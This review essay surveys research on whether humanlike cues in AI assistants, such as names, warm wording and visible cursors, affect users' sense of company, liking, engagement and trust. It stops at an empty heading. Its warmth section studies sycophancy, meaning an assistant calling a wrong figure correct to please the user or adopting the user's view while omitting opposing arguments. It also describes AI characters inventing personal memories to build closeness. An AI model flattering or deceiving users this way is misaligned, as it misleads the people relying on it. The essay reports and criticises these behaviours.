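# Whether humanlike design in AI assistants helps or harms the people who use them

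## What makes an assistant humanlike

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Companies often give them humanlike features, such as a name, a friendly manner or a voice. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied how people respond to such features in computers, and their findings bear on whether these features help or hinder the people who use an assistant.

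Suppose a user asks two assistants to shorten the opening paragraph of a report, and both produce the same new version, half as long as the original. The first, labelled "Assistant", replaces the paragraph at once and shows an undo button. The second, named Maya, greets the user and remarks on how tricky openings are. Three dots pulse for a few seconds, then a coloured cursor tagged "Maya" moves up the page, selects the paragraph and types the new version letter by letter.

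A user might enjoy Maya's company, or follow the edit more easily because they can watch it happen. They might also feel hurried, stop writing to watch the cursor, or find small talk out of place in a text editor.

### Kinds of humanlike cue

A humanlike cue is any feature of an assistant's identity, language, appearance, voice, timing or visible activity that resembles a person's. *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021) uses three groups of cues for text-based agents: human identity, verbal and nonverbal. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) lists examples of each. Identity cues include a name, a gender and the use of "I"; a portrait also fits here. Verbal cues are in the wording, such as Maya's greeting and small talk. Nonverbal cues accompany the words, such as typing dots, a pause before the reply or an emoticon.

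Maya's cursor fits none of these groups well. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) separates an assistant's lasting qualities, such as its voice or personality, from interactional cues, which are when the assistant acts and how the screen shows the action. Interactional cues include synchronous suggestions, which appear while the user is still working, and the AI cursor, an on-screen pointer that moves, selects and types as a human co-editor would. A designer could keep or remove Maya's cursor independently of the name and the chatty tone.

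Timing counts here as nonverbal when a pause only delays a reply the user asked for. It counts as interactional when it determines whether the assistant acts while the user is working or waits for a request.

Other researchers classify the cues differently. In *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents*, Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues (2019) sort them into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible cues. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) add a category of "cognitive" cues for language models, the systems behind most current assistants. It covers output that looks like deliberation, such as a visible self-correction or an expression of doubt. Borges and Gill argue that an agent with its own phone number and a place in a group chat makes a stronger impression than any name or avatar on a screen. Their evidence is thin so far, consisting of one author's two months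 of living with a self-built agent and twelve interviews.

The effect of a humanlike cue depends on the other cues that accompany it. In an online experiment, Seeger and colleagues found that nonverbal cues made an agent seem less human when used alone, but more human when combined with a human identity or humanlike wording. For example, if an agent is labeled "Assistant", its typing dots may just look like a software delay.

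### Anthropomorphism and social presence

A cue belongs to the assistant. What the user makes of it is a separate matter, and two responses need separate names.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as intentions or emotions, to something nonhuman. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that it can arise without humanlike design, as when someone sees a sad face in a car's headlights, and that humanlike design does not guarantee it. A six-country experiment with 2,400 participants supports the second point. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a neutral chatbot with a robot emoji, and others a warm, informal one with a human emoji, a local first name and a varying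 response speed. The most humanlike version raised ratings of humanlikeness overall, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan.

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being during an interaction. It concerns whether the user feels alone more than what the machine is.

Attributing human states to an assistant and sensing its company can each occur without much of the other. Someone who reads the log of a job that an assistant finished overnight may decide that it "got bored" halfway through, but have no sense of company because nothing is happening now. A writer who notices an unnamed cursor moving two lines below may feel that somebody is there, but would readily deny that the cursor has thoughts or feelings.

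Researchers usually measure social presence with a questionnaire straight after the interaction. *Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018), which compared chatbots named Emma and ChatBotX, used seven items on a ten-point scale. They included "How much did you feel as if you were alone?" and a question about how far the user felt that the chatbot was responding to them. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) measured anthropomorphism by how far participants agreed with statements such as "The agent has a mind of its own" and "The agent has free will."

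Social presence and the attribution of human qualities are easier to separate as concepts than as measurements. Araujo's social presence scale includes the feeling of interacting with "an intelligent being", which is close to a question about whether users perceive a mind. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* counts warmth as part of social presence, but users might also attribute warmth to a machine as a human quality. When a study reports that a cue raised both responses, overlap in the questions may be part of the reason they rose together.

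### Computers as social actors

A name or a line of friendly text can produce a social response even in an adult who knows they are dealing with a program. Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in the 1990s, that "computers are social actors" (CASA). They argued that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, and that very slight cues are enough to trigger this.

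*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) uses evolution to explain why people respond socially to machines. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain came to respond to social behavior automatically. On this account, people can treat a machine as a tool, but doing so takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy with something else.

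Reeves and Nass's central experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder evaluation when the person being evaluated asks for it than when someone else does. In the experiment, twenty-two people learned facts about American life from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. After twenty facts, the computer gave them a test, marked it and displayed a message praising its own performance as a tutor. Half the participants then evaluated the computer on the same machine, while the other half answered the same questions on a different computer across the room. Those who stayed at the original machine rated it higher on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, and their answers varied less, as polite answers tend to.

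Two follow-up experiments narrowed the possible explanations. Participants who evaluated the tutor on paper were also franker than those who used the tutoring machine, so the position of the other computer was not the cause. Replacing text with recorded speech produced the same pattern, though no stronger. To check whether participants were sparing the programmer's feelings, Reeves and Nass asked them, and none reported having thought of a programmer. Those who had used two computers assumed that one programmer was responsible for both, which would have given them the same reason to be kind at either machine.

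All the participants were experienced computer users. When the researchers told them the prediction, every one said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

### Responding without believing

That denial marks the difference between a mindless social response, in which a person reacts to a social cue without thinking about what produced it, and a considered belief that the computer has feelings to hurt. Reeves and Nass reserve the word "anthropomorphism" for the belief, which they regard as rare.

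Later researchers broadened the term "anthropomorphism" to include both mindful and mindless forms. Araujo measures the mindful form by asking people directly whether a chatbot is human-like or machine-like, lifelike or artificial, and the mindless form by asking them to rate how well the words "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" describe it. The method comes from Kim and Sundar, who found in 2012 that people who denied treating a website in human terms were more likely to attribute personal qualities to it.

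Adjectives are weak evidence by themselves, because a person can call a website friendly, as they might a kitchen, without any social reflex. The politeness experiment is more persuasive because it found a change in what people did. In *The right kind of human-like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) tested measures on 373 people and recommended using direct and indirect questions together, since the two pick up different things.

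Asking people directly to rate a chatbot's consciousness also reveals little about what they would maintain on reflection. In another experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes. On a rating scale, 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot grasped their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it responded (22.5%).

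People can respond strongly to an assistant even when they firmly deny that it has human qualities. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people with chatbot companions, describes users who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Borges and Gill describe the same tension with their own agent: "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one."

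### Whether the effect lasts

If the social response comes from an ancient and automatic habit of the brain, thirty years of familiarity with computers should not weaken it. Heyselaar (2023) tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants, the original scripts and a plain desktop computer. In the original, which by Heyselaar's account had ten people in each condition, participants rated the tutoring computer 5.6 on average when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on another one. In the replication, the average was 5.7 in both conditions, and the spread of answers did not differ either.

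Heyselaar suggests that people responded socially to computers in the early 1990s because the experience was novel. Most users wrote documents and email, and they weren't used to a machine that taught them and praised itself. On this account, social responses to a new technology fade as it becomes ordinary, so people would eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too.

The null result is good evidence against a medium-sized effect, but the sample could have missed a small one. Heyselaar also notes that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both averages are close to the "polite" average from the original experiment, which fits this explanation. But the similarity is weak evidence, because the experiments were three decades apart and used different student populations.

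Studies of newer systems mostly show a weaker effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier chatbot experiment and found that a conversational human style still increased social presence, but effects were generally smaller than before. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues in which politeness towards AI declined during an interaction, faster than politeness between people did.

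Researchers disagree about what is changing. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer cues than a desktop computer. The "still emerging" argument is becoming less convincing for a technology with more than a billion users. Borges and Gill think the threshold has risen, so a bare text box no longer triggers a social response but a richer set of cues can. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another possibility, that experienced users develop separate habits for machines and stop using the ones they have for people. Heyselaar's result is compatible with either of the last two accounts.

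Recent evidence suggests that people don't respond to machines exactly as they do to humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners matched for performance. People behaved less generously towards artificial partners, by 0.65 of a standard deviation. They also felt less social presence with them, by 0.28, though the researchers call this small gap uncertain. People relied on the two kinds of partner about equally and performed their tasks about equally well. Because these studies compared machines with humans, they don't show what happens when a designer makes one machine more humanlike than another.

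### What the studies measure

Research on that narrower comparison records four kinds of outcome: feelings, stated preferences, choices and task performance.

Feelings are what users experience during or after the interaction, including company, comfort, the sense of being watched, and the unease that the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts for nearly human things. Stated preferences are what users say they want. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, for instance, asked people whether they would prefer a more or less humanlike system than the one they had just used. Choices are what users do when they have options, such as accepting a suggestion, switching a feature off, or staking money on a partner in an economic game. Task performance covers speed, accuracy and the quality of the finished work. It has to be measured separately from feelings, because a writer may feel that an assistant made the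 work go faster when timing would show otherwise.

The four can disagree. Maya's user might feel accompanied, say in a survey that they would prefer the plain assistant, leave Maya switched on anyway, and finish the report no sooner. Similarly, participants in the politeness experiment changed their evaluations depending on which machine asked for them, but were sure they had not.

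## How humanlike cues create social presence, and what follows from it

The usual argument for humanlike design is that a name or a friendly greeting leads the user to attribute human qualities to the assistant. The assistant then feels like company, which the user likes, so they come back more often. By this argument, Maya's small talk about tricky openings would eventually bring the writer back to the text editor.

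A humanlike cue can make an assistant seem more human without creating social presence or increasing use, so each effect needs its own evidence. Experiments show fairly consistently that humanlike wording makes an assistant seem more human, and that people give higher ratings to chatbots with good conversational manners. The effect on social presence is small and less consistent. There is little evidence that people go on to use the assistant more, although they may write more during a single conversation.

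### From cues to anthropomorphism

Wording seems to matter more than names and pictures. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, participants judged several health chatbots. Humanlike wording raised their average rating of how natural, humanlike, conscious and lifelike a chatbot was from 3.76 to 4.83, and of how likeable, sociable and friendly it was from 4.57 to 5.60. Appearance had a weaker effect. When the wording was machinelike, participants rated a moderately humanlike appearance slightly higher for friendliness than a less humanlike one (4.52 against 4.20), but the difference almost disappeared when the wording was humanlike.

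*Why should I use social chatbots?* describes an experiment that varied only the names and appearances of five chatbots. Participants gave the humanlike versions an average anthropomorphism rating of 3.62 and the generic versions 3.56, a difference that could be due to chance.

Araujo varied a chatbot's name and wording together in an experiment where 175 people had up to three minutes to change the delivery address on an order of flowers. Half messaged Emma, a chatbot that used informal language and responded to "hello" and "goodbye". The others messaged ChatBotX, which used computer-like language and responded to "start" and "quit". Neither had a profile picture. Participants rated Emma 1.17 points more humanlike on a seven-point scale, and 1.39 points higher on a ten-point scale that used words such as "friendly" and "sociable".

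In the health chatbot experiment, each participant saw several versions, so people could easily notice what the researchers had changed and rate the chatbots accordingly. Araujo's participants each saw only one chatbot, so this is less likely to explain the results for Emma.

### From cues to social presence

An assistant that seems human may still not feel like company. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled 25 studies with 2,498 participants that compared a more humanlike cue with a more machinelike one. Most of the studies concerned social robots, though the search also covered chatbots and voice assistants. The average correlation between humanlike cues and social presence was 0.17 or 0.18, depending on how the researchers treated studies that reported a null result without figures.

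A correlation of 0.17 is small. It corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If we picked one person at random from those who met the humanlike version and one from those who met the machinelike version, the first would report more social presence about 60% of the time. If the cue made no difference, that figure would be 50%.

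The average hides large differences between kinds of cue:

| Type of cue | Studies | Participants | Correlation with social presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4 | 239 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Language | 5 | 627 | 0.12 |
| Voice | 7 | 1,215 | 0.16 |
| Movement | 4 | 230 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Touch and other cues | 4 | 163 | 0.45 |
| Face | 1 | 24 | 0.69 |

The largest figure comes from a single study of 24 people. The movement studies were also small, and their results varied so much that the true average effect could be zero. The language row is the most relevant to a text assistant. Its five studies had fairly consistent results and showed a weak effect. Xu and colleagues searched the literature only up to May 2020, before the current generation of assistants.

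Newer and older chatbot experiments have produced different results on whether humanlike wording raises social presence. It clearly did in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*. In Araujo's experiment, the chatbot Emma seemed more human than ChatBotX but did not create a significantly stronger sense of social presence.

Araujo's data contain one exception. Before the chat, half the participants read that they would be talking to "a virtual agent powered by artificial intelligence", while the rest read only "a virtual agent". Among those told about AI, Emma scored about one point higher than ChatBotX on the ten-point social presence scale. The gap seems to come largely from a drop in ChatBotX's score. Mentioning AI lowered it by 0.95 points, perhaps because it reminded people that they were dealing with a machine and nothing in the conversation suggested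 otherwise.

Araujo suggests that exchanging messages may be enough to create social presence. If so, ChatBotX already felt like company because it replied, and Emma's humanlike manner added little. This would apply even more to current assistants, which reply fluently to almost anything. A designer who wants users to feel accompanied may be able to create most of that feeling with a plain assistant that responds well.

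### From social presence to liking

Araujo's experiment is an early example of social presence as a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. After the chat, participants rated their general attitude to the flower company, their satisfaction with how it had handled the request, and their emotional connection with it. The questions about emotional connection covered whether the company "actually cares about me" and "really understands me".

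Emma raised emotional connection by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale compared with ChatBotX. Araujo estimated that 0.24 of those points came through social presence, and neither form of anthropomorphism contributed significantly. Emma had no significant effect on satisfaction or general attitude, either directly or through social presence. The chatbots completed the address change for 91% of participants, so most may have had little reason to care how the chatbot spoke.

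The mediation result is less secure than it looks. Cues can work through social presence only if they raise it, and in the main analysis they did not reliably do so. The analyses of satisfaction and attitude depend on the same step, and both produced wide ranges of estimates that included zero, so it is unclear why the estimate for emotional connection is so much more precise. Participants also rated social presence and the company in the same sitting, so a pleasant chat could have raised both ratings without one causing the other.

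An experiment with sound shows that social presence can rise while liking falls. Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, asked 24 people to hold four three-minute conversations with a voice agent about everyday subjects, such as a recent holiday. In some conversations, the voice seemed to come from a particular place in the room and move around. In some, participants also heard sounds of the agent's activity, including walking, typing, stapling papers and pouring a glass of water. The researchers modelled these sounds on a colleague who potters about while chatting.

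Both the moving voice and the sounds of activity made participants feel more strongly that the agent was in the room with them. Four people said the moving voice made them turn to look. But the moving voice did not make the agent more likeable, and the sounds of activity made it less likeable. With the sounds, participants felt that they and the agent paid less attention to each other and understood each other less well. They ranked those conversations lower and exchanged about 20 fewer words, in conversations that averaged about 400.

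The agent sounded busy with something else, which may be why people found it inattentive. The study was small and its participants were all between 18 and 34, but each person experienced all four versions, which makes the separation fairly convincing. What the agent seems to be doing matters, as well as whether the user feels its presence.

Zhou and colleagues' review of comparisons between artificial and human partners found a similar pattern. People felt slightly less social presence with artificial partners and liked them less, by 0.35 of a standard deviation, but they were about equally satisfied with the interaction and about equally willing to interact with the partner again. In competitive or otherwise opposed interactions, they were more satisfied with the artificial partner.

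### From liking to use

The best summary of whether a text chatbot's manners change people's opinions and behavior is a health care review, *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It covered 31 experiments and pooled the results of 25, which had 4,525 participants. Almost all the chatbots used text, and their uses included supporting mental health, encouraging healthier habits and giving medical information.

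The researchers looked for experiments that varied a chatbot's social skills in conversation. They found eleven skills, including small talk, humor, politeness and referring back to what the user had said earlier. Empathetic replies were the most common and appeared in 18 studies. In six studies the chatbot disclosed things about itself. In one of these, it described its own experiences and feelings about exams before asking students about theirs. The review left out experiments on names, gender and appearance, as well as those on agents with animated or physical bodies.

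Qin and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Better social skills raised people's evaluations of the chatbot by 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Psychological outcomes, such as mood, stress and feeling understood, improved by 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78). The effect on use was only 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26), so the true effect could be zero or a modest gain. "Use" included intentions to use the chatbot as well as behavior such as how much people disclosed to it.

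An effect of 0.45 means that if we randomly picked one user of the more sociable chatbot and one user of the less sociable one, the first would give the higher rating about 62% of the time. The first would score higher on use about 53% of the time. A company could reasonably expect better reviews from the more sociable chatbot, but would have little basis for forecasting more users.

The results for evaluations and psychological outcomes varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Participants' average age, the health topic, and whether people chatted with a working system or only read or watched a conversation did not account for the variation. Effects on use and psychological outcomes were smaller in more recently published studies. This fits the idea that social responses weaken as a technology becomes familiar, but the psychological studies all came after 2019, which is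 too short a period to establish a trend.

Qin and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies with null results. Dissertations, conference papers and journal articles gave similar results. Small studies did not report markedly larger effects than big ones, though the test for psychological outcomes came close to significance (p = 0.06). Most of these tests included around ten to twenty studies, so they could easily miss a moderate bias.

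Study quality is a bigger concern. The researchers judged that one of the 25 studies had a low risk of bias, 13 raised some concerns, and 11 had a high risk. Some of the eleven skills also make a chatbot more useful, not only more sociable. A chatbot that explains its diagnosis or remembers what the user said may earn a higher rating because it helps more. The pooled figure of 0.45 is therefore probably too high an estimate of the effect of humanlike manners alone.

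Research on customers is somewhat more positive. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey*, which covered 42 articles, found positive effects overall but no effect on customers' negative attitudes. The size of the effect depended partly on how the service turned out.

Names and pictures have at most a small effect on whether people intend to use a chatbot. *Why should I use social chatbots?* reports an experiment on five social chatbots in which people were slightly more willing to use the versions with human names and appearances. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for age and gender.

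### A test of engagement and trust

Most of these studies took place in one country and examined one or two steps of the chain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran two larger experiments, with 3,500 people in total across ten countries, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one, described earlier, 1,100 people chatted with a standard version and then said what had made it seem human or not. In the other, 2,400 people from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each chatted with one of four versions, some more humanlike than others. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

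The four versions came from switching two packages of cues on or off. The first, "design characteristics", covered the human emoji, local first name, informal tone and varying response speed already mentioned, plus replies of varying length. The second, "conversational sociability", made the chatbot warm and empathetic, and had it ask social follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Without this second package, the chatbot kept to facts and the task.

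People rated the chatbot 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale with both packages on than with both off (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The design package alone added 0.204 points and the sociability package alone added 0.181, which together almost exactly equal the combined effect, so neither package seems to have depended on the other. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding by Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl that nonverbal cues backfired unless a human identity or humanlike wording accompanied them, because the design package already included a name and informal wording and so did not test nonverbal cues in isolation.

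People with the most humanlike chatbot also sent more messages than people with the least humanlike one. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which means that in about 57 of 100 random pairs with one person from each group, the person with the most humanlike chatbot would have sent more messages. Their ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change.

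Trust did not change either. The researchers measured it with a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return, so the more participants expected to get back, the more reason they had to send. They sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002).

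A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small to detect one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues checked for this with equivalence tests, which show whether the data can rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.2 standard deviations, a conventionally small effect, and the data ruled out anything larger in either direction. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the data were at least 11.9 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

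Adding a few humanlike cues did not make people more willing to risk money on the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether a system seems able and willing to help, and the cues did not change people's view of that. The game is a narrow test, though. Participants knew the chatbot was playing to maximize its own points, which is not how people normally think of an assistant. Sending a chatbot money is also different from believing what it says, and warmth may affect belief differently.

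### Differences between countries

In the experiment with the standard chatbot, countries fell into two groups by how humanlike participants rated it. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally further from the United States, but with only ten countries this pattern could easily be chance. Frequent AI users rated the chatbot about as humanlike as infrequent users did, which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity makes chatbots seem less human.

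The contrast between Brazil and Japan has drawn the most attention. In Brazil, humanlike cues made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. They also engaged more during the chat. In Japan, people who used the version with only the design package were less inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend or trust it. The researchers suggest that the cues may have seemed inauthentic to Japanese participants, a possible case of unease at something almost human.

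These national results are much weaker evidence than the pooled ones. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not much less. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

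The results are a good reason to test a design in each country before releasing it there, but not to give every Brazilian user a chatty assistant and every Japanese user a plain one.

### What people mean by "more humanlike"

After talking to the standard chatbot, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a "more" or "much more" humanlike system. This is the clearest evidence that people want humanlike assistants, but how strong it is depends on what participants took "humanlike" to mean.

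The explanations participants gave in their own words were mostly about how well the conversation worked: its flow, the chatbot's grasp of their perspective and its speed. Authenticity came next, at 18.4%. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, though 78% had rated the chatbot as empathetic when asked about it in a questionnaire.

These percentages are approximate. Three researchers developed a list of 38 topics, and a language model sorted the answers into them. When two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of the answers, their agreement was low, averaging 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages also combine praise and criticism, so the people who mentioned speed include some who thought the chatbot was fast and some who thought it was slow.

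Still, the answers suggest that many people who asked for a more humanlike system wanted one that followed the conversation better. An assistant could do this without a name or small talk. Participants also had no more humanlike version to compare, and people who can see both do not always pick the more humanlike answer.

### Whether longer conversations help the user

The rise in messages is the main behavioral effect that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found, and developers often treat such engagement as a sign of success. More messages can be good for a provider because they may lead to a habit, a subscription or more data about the user. Whether they are good for the user depends on what the user came for. Someone who enjoys talking about food may welcome a longer exchange, while someone who wants to change a delivery address would be better off with a shorter one.

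A message count cannot distinguish between these cases. The more sociable chatbot was designed to ask follow-up questions, and people usually answer questions, so some of the additional messages may have been politeness. The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, which gave people more to read and respond to. The researchers describe this as a loop in which each side's longer messages encouraged the other's.

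The result also does not show that people would stay longer. In the experiment with the standard chatbot, conversations lasted at least four minutes and ended automatically after about five. If the comparison of the four versions used the same limits, people sent the humanlike chatbot more messages in roughly the same time, but they could not have talked to it for much longer.

The conversations were also in text, mostly about food, cooking and other everyday topics, and used a single model that is now more than two years old. People seeking medical advice or emotional support might respond differently, as might people talking to a voice assistant. Reactions to a few minutes with a new chatbot are also a poor predictor of reactions after months of use, when people may find its small talk comforting or irritating.

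Better evidence of a benefit would come from what happens to users afterwards. Qin and colleagues found improvements in mood, stress and feeling understood, which are a real benefit, particularly for people who turn to a chatbot for support. The average effect on health itself was 0.18 and not significant. It came from only three studies, and leaving out one study at a time gave averages ranging from zero to 0.44. Many of the measures also recorded intentions, such as planning to cook a recommended recipe, rather than whether anyone became healthier.

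Researchers have begun to follow users for longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who anthropomorphized a companion chatbot more also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). These differences in anthropomorphism came from the participants themselves, so the correlation does not show that a more humanlike design would have increased the chatbot's impact. The study also measured only the size of the impact, not whether it helped or harmed those relationships.

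## Warmth, comfort and misplaced trust

Warmth is the humanlike cue with the clearest benefit. In Qin and colleagues' review, chatbots with stronger social skills, most often empathy, left people feeling better. The harm is harder to notice, because a kind reply can feel just as good when it is wrong.

A warm manner is different from agreement. Suppose a writer tells Maya that it has been a long day and that the sales figure in the second paragraph is surely fine. Maya could sympathize about the long day and still point out that the figure is wrong. If Maya calls the figure correct because the writer hopes it is, Maya is agreeing at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy.

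Users trust an assistant when they are willing to rely on it, but that trust is warranted only as far as the assistant is accurate. A cue that raises trust without improving accuracy encourages over-reliance, where people follow advice they should have checked.

### Comfort from a machine

After a snub or a rude remark, people may want to talk to someone but worry about what that person will think of them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) tested whether support from an AI avoids this problem. In a pilot study, people expected AI systems to be much less inclined than humans to judge others (3.76 versus 6.20 on a seven-point scale) and much less capable of empathy (2.69 versus 6.41). Six experiments followed, with 3,341 employed adults in the United States.

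In the first experiment, participants imagined working in a university bookstore and arriving 30 minutes late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it made them feel, and then listened to a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI. In later experiments, participants described a bad encounter of their own and received live replies. The table gives the differences between AI and human support in standard deviations, all in favor of the AI.

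| Participants | Source of the support | Advantage of AI support |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Same recording, labeled as a coworker or an AI | Fear of judgment 0.44, anxiety 0.57, stress 0.37, negative feelings 0.28 |
| 1,099 | Same recording, labeled as a coworker, a hotline worker or an AI | Fear of judgment 0.34, anxiety 0.30, stress 0.27, negative feelings 0.23 |
| 448 | A real person or a chatbot, one message each | Fear of judgment 0.43; no significant difference in anxiety, stress or negative feelings |
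| 499 | Same chatbot, labeled as a hotline worker or an AI | More empathy than expected 0.28 |
| 294 | Same chatbot, labeled as a hotline worker or an AI | More empathy than expected 0.35, perceived effectiveness 0.33 |
| 401 | A real person or a chatbot, in a longer chat | No significant difference in perceived effectiveness |

The AI did better overall when the support was identical and only the label changed. When real people provided the human support, participants still feared judgment less with the AI, but they felt no better afterwards than those supported by a person. Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted an overall difference in these comparisons, because the quality of the replies varied. They point instead to an indirect effect, in which the AI lowered fear of judgment and people with less fear felt less stressed. That supports their explanation, but users would care more that,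 overall, the chatbot did about as well as a stranger the researchers had paid to be supportive.

These results are encouraging for an assistant that is openly an AI, because the comfort came partly from knowing that no person was listening. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that making an AI too humanlike could bring back the fear of judgment, but they did not test this, because they never compared more and less humanlike chatbots.

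The benefit may also shrink as people get used to chatbots, because an assistant can exceed their expectations of empathy only while those expectations are low. The two experiments with clear gains in well-being took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the support, so the experiments don't show whether the gains lasted. They also don't show how much the support helped compared with none, because every participant received some.

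### Closeness and the AI label

Being openly artificial is a disadvantage when the aim is a relationship. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people felt to someone they had just met online. In two linked trials, 492 students from German universities exchanged written answers to eight questions with a partner. Some answered small-talk questions, while others answered more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. Afterwards, they showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more from one picture to the next.

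The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, some from real students and the rest from six student characters invented by PaLM 2, a Google language model. When participants believed every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters than to the real students after the personal questions (4.48 against 3.85). After small talk, the difference was not significant.

The AI characters used more words about themselves, their emotions and their social lives, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. But there were only six sets of answers from each source, so a few unusually open or reserved partners could have produced much of the difference.

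In the second trial, which used only the personal questions, the AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who saw that label also wrote about 8% less, which suggests they made less effort. Still, people who knew they were reading an AI's answers felt about one point closer at the end of the conversation than at the start. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for this is weak, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.16).

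Users are therefore likely to feel some closeness to an openly artificial assistant, but it could not honestly create that closeness as these characters did, by describing memories and friendships that had never existed. It could still ask about a memory the user treasures and respond kindly, but these trials don't show how much closeness that would create.

### Whether a warm manner raises trust

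Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's manner separately from whether it agreed with the user. In their experiment, 224 people in the United States discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. Half talked to one that praised them and their ideas, and half to a neutral, more formal one. In each group, some chatbots adopted the user's opinion and argued only for that side, while the others kept presenting both sides.

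The complimentary manner raised social presence from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. People who felt more social presence also trusted the chatbot more. From these two results, Sun and Wang estimated that, by increasing social presence, the complimentary manner raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.16 points and emotional trust by 0.27.

It is unclear how much of this came from praise. The two manners received almost the same ratings (4.97 and 4.81) for how complimentary, warm and polite the chatbot had been. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so people may have been responding to the informal style instead.

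People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it agreed with them than when it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03), but they found a chatbot with a neutral tone more authentic when it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). Users may recognize compliments combined with agreement as insincere, but take agreement alone as an honest second opinion. Removing the compliments from a sycophantic assistant could therefore make it more misleading.

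Users had no better information to justify their extra trust. Every chatbot drew on the same material about self-driving cars, and the ones that agreed with the user left out the opposing arguments.

### Why the trust results differ

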